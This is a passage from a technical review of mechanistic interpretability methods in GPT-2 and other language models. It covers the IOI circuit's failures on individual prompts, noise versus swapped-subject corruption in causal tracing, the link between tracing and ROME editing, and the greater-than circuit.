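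The measure is also extremely fine-grained, because two circuits overlap only where they use exactly the same combinations of edge and direction, and GPT-2 small has 658,944 possible combinations. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits by heads and MLP layers alone, different templates looked more alike. Pythia's circuits for "working at the" and "commuting to the" contained many of the same heads with nearly matching signals, attached to different words. This agrees with the DoubleIO result, where the heads stayed the same and the connections changed.

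For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues also looked at why the two orders differ. Name mover 9.9 appears in both representative circuits, but its incoming signals point in opposing directions. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token. In the ABBA example, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer comes first, and the signals that identify it concern sentence structure more generally. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals.)

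Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms, but one mechanism with a position variable would also send different signals to head 9.9. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the subject's position, which differs between the two orders. The extra heads that mark "Kelly" in the BABA case are some evidence for two mechanisms. But the two example sentences differ in wording as well as in order, so this comparison can't settle the question.

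Averaging an edge's scores over both orders would hide the difference between them. An edge that matters in only one order would get a diluted score, and an edge that raises the logit difference by 0.5 in one order and lowers it by 0.5 in the other would get a score of zero.

### Single prompts where the circuit gives the wrong name

Averages can also hide failures that are rare. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the IOI circuit departs furthest from GPT-2 small. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's. Outside the circuit they used resample ablation, with corrupted prompts that had different names but the same object and place. Over a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, the results were:

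| Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |

The worst 0.1% of pairs contribute less than 0.01 to the mean of 0.59, because even if they all reached the maximum of 8.83, they would add only about 0.009. A researcher who looked only at the mean would not notice them.

The sentences on which the circuit fails are ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit of 20.96 against 14.43 for its next choice, "the". In all ten worst pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's top prediction is the subject, the name it should suppress.

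They suspect that romantic objects are involved, perhaps because components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Four of the ten sentences involve a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring, all from a list of only eight objects. However, all ten also share the wording "had a lot of fun at the", so the object may not be the only cause. In three of them, including the Stephen and Jacob sentence, the corrupted prompt begins with the subject's name, so resample ablation may itself have inserted the wrong answer. Li and Janson would call this spoofing, but it can't explain the other seven sentences.

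Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a harsher test, in which any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one, so the object and place could differ too. The mean divergence rose to 5.15. They defend the test by arguing that nothing in Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit depends on the object or the place. That is a fair challenge to the account, and the circuit does badly on it on average, not only in the worst cases.

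Not every circuit has large worst cases. With matched corrupted prompts, a circuit for completing a range of years never diverged by more than 0.60. Checking for large divergences also takes few samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula by which 1,049 independently sampled pairs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

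### Prompts the model gets wrong

In those examples the model was right and the circuit was wrong, but a prompt set can also include sentences on which the model itself fails, and these count toward the average too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the indirect object. The model got 239 right, or 79.7%.

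Most of the errors occurred in sentences about giving "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255, which used objects such as "a book" or "the flowers". Across five random draws of the prompt set, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model had confused two senses of the word. But with that feature removed, the model got two of those 45 prompts right instead of three. It was also the top feature in only one of the five draws, so the cause of the failures is still unknown.

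Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring is stricter than the scoring behind Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3%, which only requires the indirect object to have a higher logit than the subject. If GPT-2 small continues "gave the keys to" with "the", it fails Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test but may pass Wang and colleagues'. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report what the model wrote instead. Their result also isn't direct evidence against the published circuit, since the eight objects in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's dataset, for instance, don't include keys.

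Swapping one ordinary object for another can change whether the model performs the task. In a circuit search on these 300 prompts, 15% of the average would come from sentences on which the model almost never produces the answer the circuit is meant to explain. Franco and colleagues avoid this by tracing only the prompts the model answers correctly. Their circuits therefore describe how the model succeeds, and finding out what goes wrong with the keys would require a separate search.

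### Claiming a circuit only for its prompt set

Wang and colleagues can reply that they claimed only to have found a circuit for sentences from their templates, judged by the average logit difference. Nainani and colleagues grant that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to generalise beyond the prompts used to find it. The reply also fits Miller and colleagues' view that the choice of prompts is part of what defines a circuit, which would make DoubleIO a different task.

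This is a reasonable answer to DoubleIO, but it is less convincing for the prompt families, because Franco and colleagues used the same kind of template as Wang and colleagues. A circuit found on the whole set can be right about the average and still not describe what happens in either order of the names. It is an answer to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso only if the claim was about the average, not about individual sentences, since "Jacob gave a necklace to" is an ordinary IOI prompt.

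The defence makes the proposed algorithm less useful for explaining the model. The algorithm is described in terms of the names in a sentence, without mentioning templates, and much of its appeal is that it is general. If the claim holds only for the templates, the algorithm is only one of several that fit them, and the evidence does not favour it over, say, one that also uses the order of the names. On DoubleIO, GPT-2 small behaves in a way that is inconsistent with the algorithm.

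A claim restricted to certain sentences is also hard to apply. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" in a new sentence must first know whether the circuit covers that sentence, and adding "Mary was happy" was enough to put a sentence outside its range. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who have safety-critical uses in mind, ask "what happens when Mary has secret plans to give an atomic bomb?" We can't tell from a circuit's good average performance on sentences about kisses, snacks and basketballs.

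One can always defend the claim by narrowing the prompt set, from IOI to ABBA sentences, then to one wording, then to a single prompt, but each step reduces what the circuit explains. Franco and colleagues accept that circuits would be a poor unit of analysis if every prompt produced an unrelated graph. Their heads recur too often for the graphs to be unrelated, but at the finest level of detail, which the researchers use to define their prompt families, the graphs of two ABBA prompts are nearly as far apart as those of any two prompts in the set.

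## Factual recall: random noise against swapped subjects

In most of the IOI experiments, the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with some of its names changed. Early research on factual recall, the ability to complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", kept the words the same and added random noise to their embeddings. When researchers instead swapped the subject for another real one, the layers that had seemed to hold the facts stood out much less.

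### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the noise scheme as part of a method called causal tracing. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. The method is a form of denoising, and only the corrupted run is new. In that run, the model processes the clean prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", but the researchers add random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The noise removes much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns. In the patched run, the researchers keep the noise and restore a chosen activation to its clean value.

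The effect of a restoration is the probability of the right answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over the statements, using ten random draws of noise for each statement.

The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time, and found strong effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

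To see which components were responsible, they restored MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers, centred on layer 17, raised the probability of the correct answer by 6.6 points, about a third of the drop caused by the noise. Restoring attention layers there raised it by at most 1.6 points, but had a larger effect at the end of the prompt.

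Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. So the clean information in the low layers has to pass through the middle MLPs to affect the answer. When they did the same with attention layers, they saw no such change.

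Meng et al. (2022) concluded that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties while processing the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

The pattern held when they also added noise to the token after the subject, and when they drew the noise from two other distributions. With noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the corrupted run differed too little from the clean run for the method to work. None of these tests replaced the subject with a different one. Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

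### The same facts with real subjects

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, swapping the subject instead of adding noise to it. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They used each prompt in turn as the clean one. They also ran the noise method, and with both methods they restored five adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token.

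With random noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in agreement with Meng and colleagues. With swapped subjects, the peak was hardly noticeable, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Both methods also gave large effects in the first three layers, but GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly influences the output in any task. GPT-2 large showed the same disparity between methods. A researcher who had started with swapped subjects would have had little reason to single out the middle layers.

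The two schemes can also differ in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J simple arithmetic problems, each preceded by two solved examples, and corrupted the two numbers in the unsolved problem. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two schemes nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda say they do not consider the noise results illusory or overly inflated, and they call the effect of the corruption method rather unpredictable.

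### Does noise break the model's mechanisms?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model "off distribution", meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike any from training and may behave in ways they never do on real text. They looked for evidence in the IOI circuit, where earlier work had established what many of the heads do. In these runs they corrupted only S2.

On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with the other name, the pattern stayed the same except that the two names switched roles. When they added noise to S2 instead, the name movers put 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism, not just the information they receive. But this is weak evidence by itself, since a model without the cue about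 which name repeats might well divide its attention between the two names.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference under replacement (a normalised value of 1.04), but only 0.49 under noise, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal under noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise sends other corrupted information to the name movers, which clean S-inhibition outputs can't correct.

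Head 0.10 also behaved anomalously under noise. It normally helps the model by detecting the repeated name, but restoring it appeared to make the model worse when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence. The head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. In the Python documentation task, noise scored by logit difference flagged seven helpful heads at the last position, compared with four for replacement. It also flagged four apparently harmful heads that replacement did not.

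Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and most of it concerns IOI rather than factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda also object that results depend heavily on the noise level. With noise slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right completion.

Swapping in a real subject doesn't entirely remove the problem of unnatural activations. The corrupted prompt is a natural sentence, but the patched run still mixes two subjects, for example by placing an activation from the Eiffel Tower in a model that is otherwise processing Kinkakuji Temple. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution. Not all such departures are harmful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to establish which ones mislead.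 It also cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. If noise moves activations further than a swapped subject does, estimates made with noise will contain more of these effects.

### Windows and metrics

The peak in the middle layers also depends on restoring several layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers, neither corruption method gave a strong peak. They also compared restoring a whole window of layers with restoring each of its layers separately and adding up the effects. In the noise experiment, with probability as the metric, restoring the whole window gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects did for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

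Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers could have a larger effect than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring adjacent layers together may stop corrupted information from flowing through that part of the model, or the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone. The second would be a real finding about the model, but only about the window as a whole. Meng and colleagues' best MLP window ran from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the model. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

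The choice of metric affects the other half of the claim, that recall happens at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at that token and divided the total by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With both noise and swapped subjects, the last subject token looks more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle subject tokens even have a larger total effect than the last one. But for either metric, the ratio of the last token's effect to the middle tokens' effect is higher with swapped subjects. Swapping subjects therefore weakens the evidence for particular layers but not for the last subject token.

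The effect of the corruption method also depends on the metric. A patch can't lower a probability below zero, so a harmful head is hard to detect if the corruption has already made the right answer very unlikely. On IOI, the average probability of the indirect object was 0.03 after replacement and 0.13 after noise. Using probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers with noise but only one with replacement. They recommend the logit difference, with which they found both heads under either corruption method.

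### What each corruption measures

Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" damages everything the model would have inferred from those tokens, including that the subject is a landmark, that it is in Europe and that it is in Paris. Restoring an activation can bring back any of this information. If Kinkakuji Temple replaces the Eiffel Tower instead, the subject is still a landmark in a city, so patching can't find components that make the answer a city, as with the Colosseum and the Louvre.

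This difference could account for some of the gap between the two peaks. If the middle MLPs partly work out what kind of thing the subject is, noise would reveal that contribution and replacement would not. A general boost to city names can't be the full explanation, because the gap remained when measured by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Kyoto", which should cancel such a boost. But later attention heads may need the information that the subject is a landmark to retrieve its city, in which case restoring that information would also raise "Paris" over "Kyoto". Zhang and Nanda's experiment can't separate this possibility from damage done by the noise.

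Their pairs also differ in how much they hold constant. Honus Wagner and Don Shula are both sportsmen, one in baseball and one in football. But another pair is the Schreckhorn, a mountain in Europe, and Afghanistan, a country in Asia, so patching between them will also pick up whatever distinguishes mountains from countries. Li and Janson object that choosing counterfactual pairs is subjective, takes human ingenuity and must be redone for every task.

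Li and Janson's alternative to noise is optimal ablation, which replaces the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 8.7% with the constant, 12.3% with noise, and 30.6% with the subject intact, so the constant removed more of the information. With noise, most components appeared to have a small positive effect, whereas with the constant a few had large effects and most had almost none. The largest effect they describe was at the last token of the prompt, where restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability.

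Noise gave a higher peak in the MLP layers than swapped subjects did, but a more diffuse picture overall than Li and Janson's constants did, so it does not always exaggerate how concentrated recall is. They fit a separate constant for each component they test, chosen to make restoring that component succeed as far as possible. Their results therefore show how well restoring each component can work at best, which differs from how much the component contributes when the model sees an unfamiliar subject.

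### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for their account, which didn't rely on noise. If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key, which stands for the subject, into a value, which stands for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key k and a value v that leads the model to answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

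W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C is estimated from the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the formula keeps the disturbance to other keys as small as possible. ROME worked well, and Meng and colleagues treated its success as support for the claim about where facts are.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, ran causal tracing on each one with noise and a window of five MLP layers, and then used ROME to edit it at various layers. Causal tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

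Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left to explain, yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located the facts by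 zeroing activations.

Hase and colleagues found the closest link between causal tracing and editing in an artificial task they call Fact Forcing, in which they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing explained an extra 3% of the variance in editing success, about double the usual figure but still very little. They attribute the improvement to the noisy input, since the other variants had ruled out the target and the objective as causes. Causal tracing therefore predicts editing slightly better when the edit has to work under the same corruption as the trace.

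They suggest that ROME succeeds at layers where tracing does not locate the fact because information accumulates over many layers and a strong change at one of them can override the rest. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still take causal tracing to show where a model's activations carry factual information, but they treat the best place to change a fact as a separate question.

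Hase and colleagues did not trace with swapped subjects, so their results don't favour swapping over noise. But they do remove a reason to trust the noise results, because ROME's success in editing a fact at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact is stored there.

### Noise in recent work

Noise corruption remains common in work on factual recall and editing, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently. Their observation may be true of circuit research. A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), presents causal tracing with noise as a representative technique for locating facts. Researchers also use the usual setting of three standard deviations to study other topics. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses it on Llama, Mistral and Pythia models to study how irrelevant context misleads them, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses it on models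 with 64 layers to study how they weigh sources. Other papers change one part of the method. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaces the noise with mean embeddings, and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores the results by the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

Newer models don't all show the pattern from GPT-2 XL. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) used noise to trace factual recall in 17 models and present four with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in detail. Early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, while early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

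Two checks on this result disagreed. When Choe and colleagues kept those attention layers at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues had done with MLPs, the effect hardly fell. When they zeroed five consecutive layers at a time, attention appeared to contribute more than the MLPs. They attribute the disagreement to the first check not properly suppressing the attention layers. But their corrupted runs used only noise, so the difference between model families could also come from how each family responds to noise.

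The wording of the prompt also matters. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, and the last prompt is vaguer than the others, but they still make it hard to say that one particular layer holds a fact.

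Model editors still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick six consecutive MLP layers in each of its models, such as layers 2 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), however, reports that follow-up work on additional models agreed with Hase and colleagues, and it looks for better ways to choose the layer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers mild support for tracing. In Gemma 3, layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, but three of those gains were under half a percentage point. The last three layers are an easy comparison, and Hase and colleagues never claimed that all layers are equally good to edit.

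Later evidence supports the general site that Meng and colleagues identified more strongly than the exact layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Noise tracing again located recall at the last subject token, in the early to middle MLP layers, though with a weaker peak than in left-to-right models. A gradient-based method found the same site, and disabling MLP layers confirmed the range of layers. Agreement between methods that damage the model in different ways is better evidence than a high peak under any one of them. The location of factual recall in Qwen is still uncertain because Choe and colleagues' checks disagreed.

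## Greater-than: a corruption that changes only the start year

The corruption in the greater-than task changes only two digits of the start year, whereas replacing one real subject with another, such as a mountain with a country, often changes several things at once.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and studied which two digits the model predicted next. Any number above 32 makes sense. (Michael Hanna later developed EAP-IG with other colleagues.)

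### The task and its score

Every prompt in the main experiment has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". The 120 nouns name things with a duration, such as a siege or a voyage. XX runs from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 and some other common years as single tokens, so Hanna and colleagues left those years out.

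Many completions are right, so they scored the model on all two-digit years together. If p(y) is the probability of year y, the probability difference is

Σ p(y) over y > YY, minus Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY.

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the paper adds a second measure, cutoff sharpness, defined as p(YY+1) − p(YY−1). GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on it.

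The model's probabilities for end years also drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages in its training text seldom last longer. Neither score measures this drop directly, since 1799 counts as a correct end for a war that began in 1732.

### What the 01 prompt removes and what it keeps

The corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", which makes almost every two-digit completion valid. Hanna and colleagues reasoned that a component that normally favours years above 32 would instead favour years above 01, pushing the model towards wrong answers.

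The corruption works partly because GPT-2 tends to predict years close to the start year. After 1701 it probably predicts years in the first two decades of the century, which are wrong for most of the clean prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a probability difference of −40.3% for the whole model on corrupted input, with a spread of 55 points. A wide spread is expected. If the clean start year is 1702, the clean and corrupted prompts allow nearly the same answers, so no patch can change the score much, but if it is 1780 they allow very different ones. Prompts with late start years therefore contribute most to the average effect.

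The two prompts have the same century, noun and sentence form, and both call for a two-digit year. Patching between them therefore can't show why the model answers with a year, why it favors a larger number at all, or how "siege" and "dynasty" might lead to different spans. A component that started the comparison in response to "lasted from … to" would have the same output in both runs, so patching it would have no effect.

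*Information Flow Routes* (2024) measures each head's contribution on a single prompt without patching, and its results give some evidence that the comparison still runs on the corrupted prompt. The heads that mattered on ordinary prompts also mattered when the start year ended in 01, since exceeding 01 still requires a comparison, but they mattered less when it ended in 00. *Information Flow Routes* presents this as a sign that patching results are fragile. The 00 result is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-2 normally reads 1700 as one token, so "17" followed by "00" would never appear in its input from ordinary text.

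The 01 prompt also has the unintended effect of making some of the circuit's heads attend less to the start year. When Hanna and colleagues patched 01 input into the parts of the heads that determine where they attend, the circuit's performance fell by 15%.

Researchers still use this corruption. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) pairs "1363 to 13" with "1301 to 13", and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) pairs the same sentence frame with a version whose start year ends in 01.

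### The circuit and its score

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. Attention heads have to bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and path patching into the MLPs led to those heads. The circuit diagram on a poster by Hanna and colleagues has eight: 5.1, 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. (The paper's main text does not list 6.1.)

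To test the circuit, they gave most of the model the 01 input and let the clean input in only through the circuit's edges. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse and corrupted only the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, close to the −40.3% for a fully corrupted model. Measured from −40.3% instead of zero, the circuit recovers about 93% of the model's performance, though this figure is rough because the two numbers come from different experiments.

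Other researchers got similar results. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a reimplementation scored 72% on prompts where the full model scored 84%. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), keeping the eight heads and all twelve MLP layers raised the score to 76.8%, so the omitted heads add little on these prompts.

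Hanna and colleagues also traced the circuit back to the input. The eight heads get the start year from three heads in the first layer and from MLPs 0 to 3, and this longer circuit scored 71.5%. But the heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, received clean input in this test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the connections into those queries, if all included, would make up more than half of the circuit's edges. Hanna and colleagues therefore explain how the start year moves through the model better than why these heads attend to it.

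### How the MLPs compare two numbers

Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens each component favours. The lens multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. The heads favour the start year itself, so they seem to copy "32" to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above it. MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8 shows no greater-than pattern and mostly affects the output through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its paths through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

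Inside MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect on the task. The rest combine to produce the comparison. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the layer's effect on the logit of year y is

effect(y) = Σ aₙ(YY) · wₙ(y),

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and wₙ(y) is the fixed amount by which that neuron raises or lowers y when active. Changing the start year only rescales a neuron's pattern, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57. A sum of neurons with different patterns can. The ten most important neurons together give an imperfect greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

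Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer for how the neurons get the right activations. The inputs to these MLPs arrange the start years in numerical order, which suggests a number line, but removing the dimensions that carry this order had little effect on the model's performance. Removing all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

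### The same circuit on other prompts

Hanna and colleagues next tried prompts that also call for two digits. The last column shows how much of GPT-2's performance remained when they ablated everything outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY, correct | 98.8% |
| The price of that [item] ranges from 17YY to 17 (in dollars) | Above YY, correct | 88.9% |
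| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY, correct | 67.8% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself, wrong | Not used |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Spread evenly around YY | Not used |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | Often 04 instead of 05 | Not used |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Above YY, wrong | Over 90% |
| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Above YY, wrong | Over 90% |

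On the rising list of years, GPT-2 also used MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding these raised the recovered share to 90.3%. On the three prompts where it did not show the greater-than behaviour, it relied on a different set of heads and MLPs.

The last two rows are the best evidence for the circuit. When a prompt says a war ended in 1732, GPT-2 wrongly predicts that it started in a later year, and the circuit accounts for the mistake. The IOI circuit did worse when the sentences changed, since on DoubleIO prompts it favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. The greater-than circuit is also active on lists of random years. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly predicts a year above the last one, but this preference fades to an even split when the list reaches about 20 years.

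These errors also show that the circuit does not depend on whether a larger number is appropriate. Something in the sentence activates it, but Hanna and colleagues leave open what that is. The 01 corruption can't identify it, because it changes only the start year. Swapping "started" and "ended" would not help much, since GPT-2 gives the same kind of answer both ways. A more useful contrast might be "1732 is smaller than 17", where the model repeats the year, but that sentence has a different structure and length.

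### Noise in place of 01

Zhang and Nanda repeated part of this analysis on 300 prompts. They either replaced YY with 01 or added random noise to YY's embedding, then restored one attention head at a time. The table lists the heads whose restoration helped the model. The probability metric is the total probability of years above YY, and the logit difference is the summed logits of later years minus those of earlier years.

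| Corruption | Metric | Heads detected as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 |
| 01 | Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| 01 | KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Noise | Probability or KL divergence | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 and also 7.11, which is outside the circuit |

Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, with only 7.10 and 9.1 in common, and call the noise results extremely noisy and out of line with earlier work. Their results show more agreement than that. Heads 7.10 and 9.1 are the only ones that every combination of corruption and metric detects, but 6.9 and 10.4 also appear under both corruptions with some metrics. Noise scored by probability detects six of the eight heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, while the 01 corruption never detects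 more than four.

The case against noise is stronger when the metric is the logit difference. Noise then adds heads 0.9 and 8.10, which are outside the circuit, and makes 6.1 look harmful, although it looks helpful when the metric is probability. With the 01 corruption, no head switches between helpful and harmful when the metric changes. As in factual recall, the additional heads may process information that only noise removes (here, that the token is a number), or they may result from damage done by the noise.

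### Learned features and no corrupted prompt

The remaining evidence comes from methods that split MLP layers into features, as sparse autoencoders do. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained one for MLP 10 of GPT-2 small and ran it on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". It ranked features by how much their activation varied with the start year, so it needed no 01 prompt. Information about the start year again reached MLP 10 through head 9.1. The three features that varied most were each active for a range of start years and made the years after that range more likely completions. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance.

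*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. Goodfire ran the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The company selected the 16 features with the strongest influence on each of the ten most likely tokens and examined them on about 100 other start years.

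The results agree with Hanna and colleagues on the general route. The graph runs from the token "11" to the end of the sentence, and the most influential features, often in later layers, favour larger numbers. One feature in layer 8 favours years above 12, and especially above 60, whatever the start year. It would favour 62 even after 1790, which surprised Goodfire but follows from the formula for MLP neurons for any feature with a fixed output pattern.

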